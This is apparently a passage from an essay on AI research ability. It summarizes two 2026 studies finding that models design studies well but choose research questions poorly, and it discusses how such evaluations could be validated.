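Two other tests from November 2026 suggest that AI is weaker at choosing problems than at working on them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in four fields of computing later wrote, and the proposals fell well short of matching them. The models were better at finding a field's general directions than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers chose.

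*IdeaTaste* shares TASTE's main weakness, since a proposal that matches no published paper may be a bad idea or a good one that everybody missed. Researchers could tell which by carrying out a random sample of proposals, including some that experts dislike, and scoring both AI and expert preferences against the results. They would have to fund some projects they expect to fail. Even that would not supply outcomes for safety research on systems that don't exist yet.
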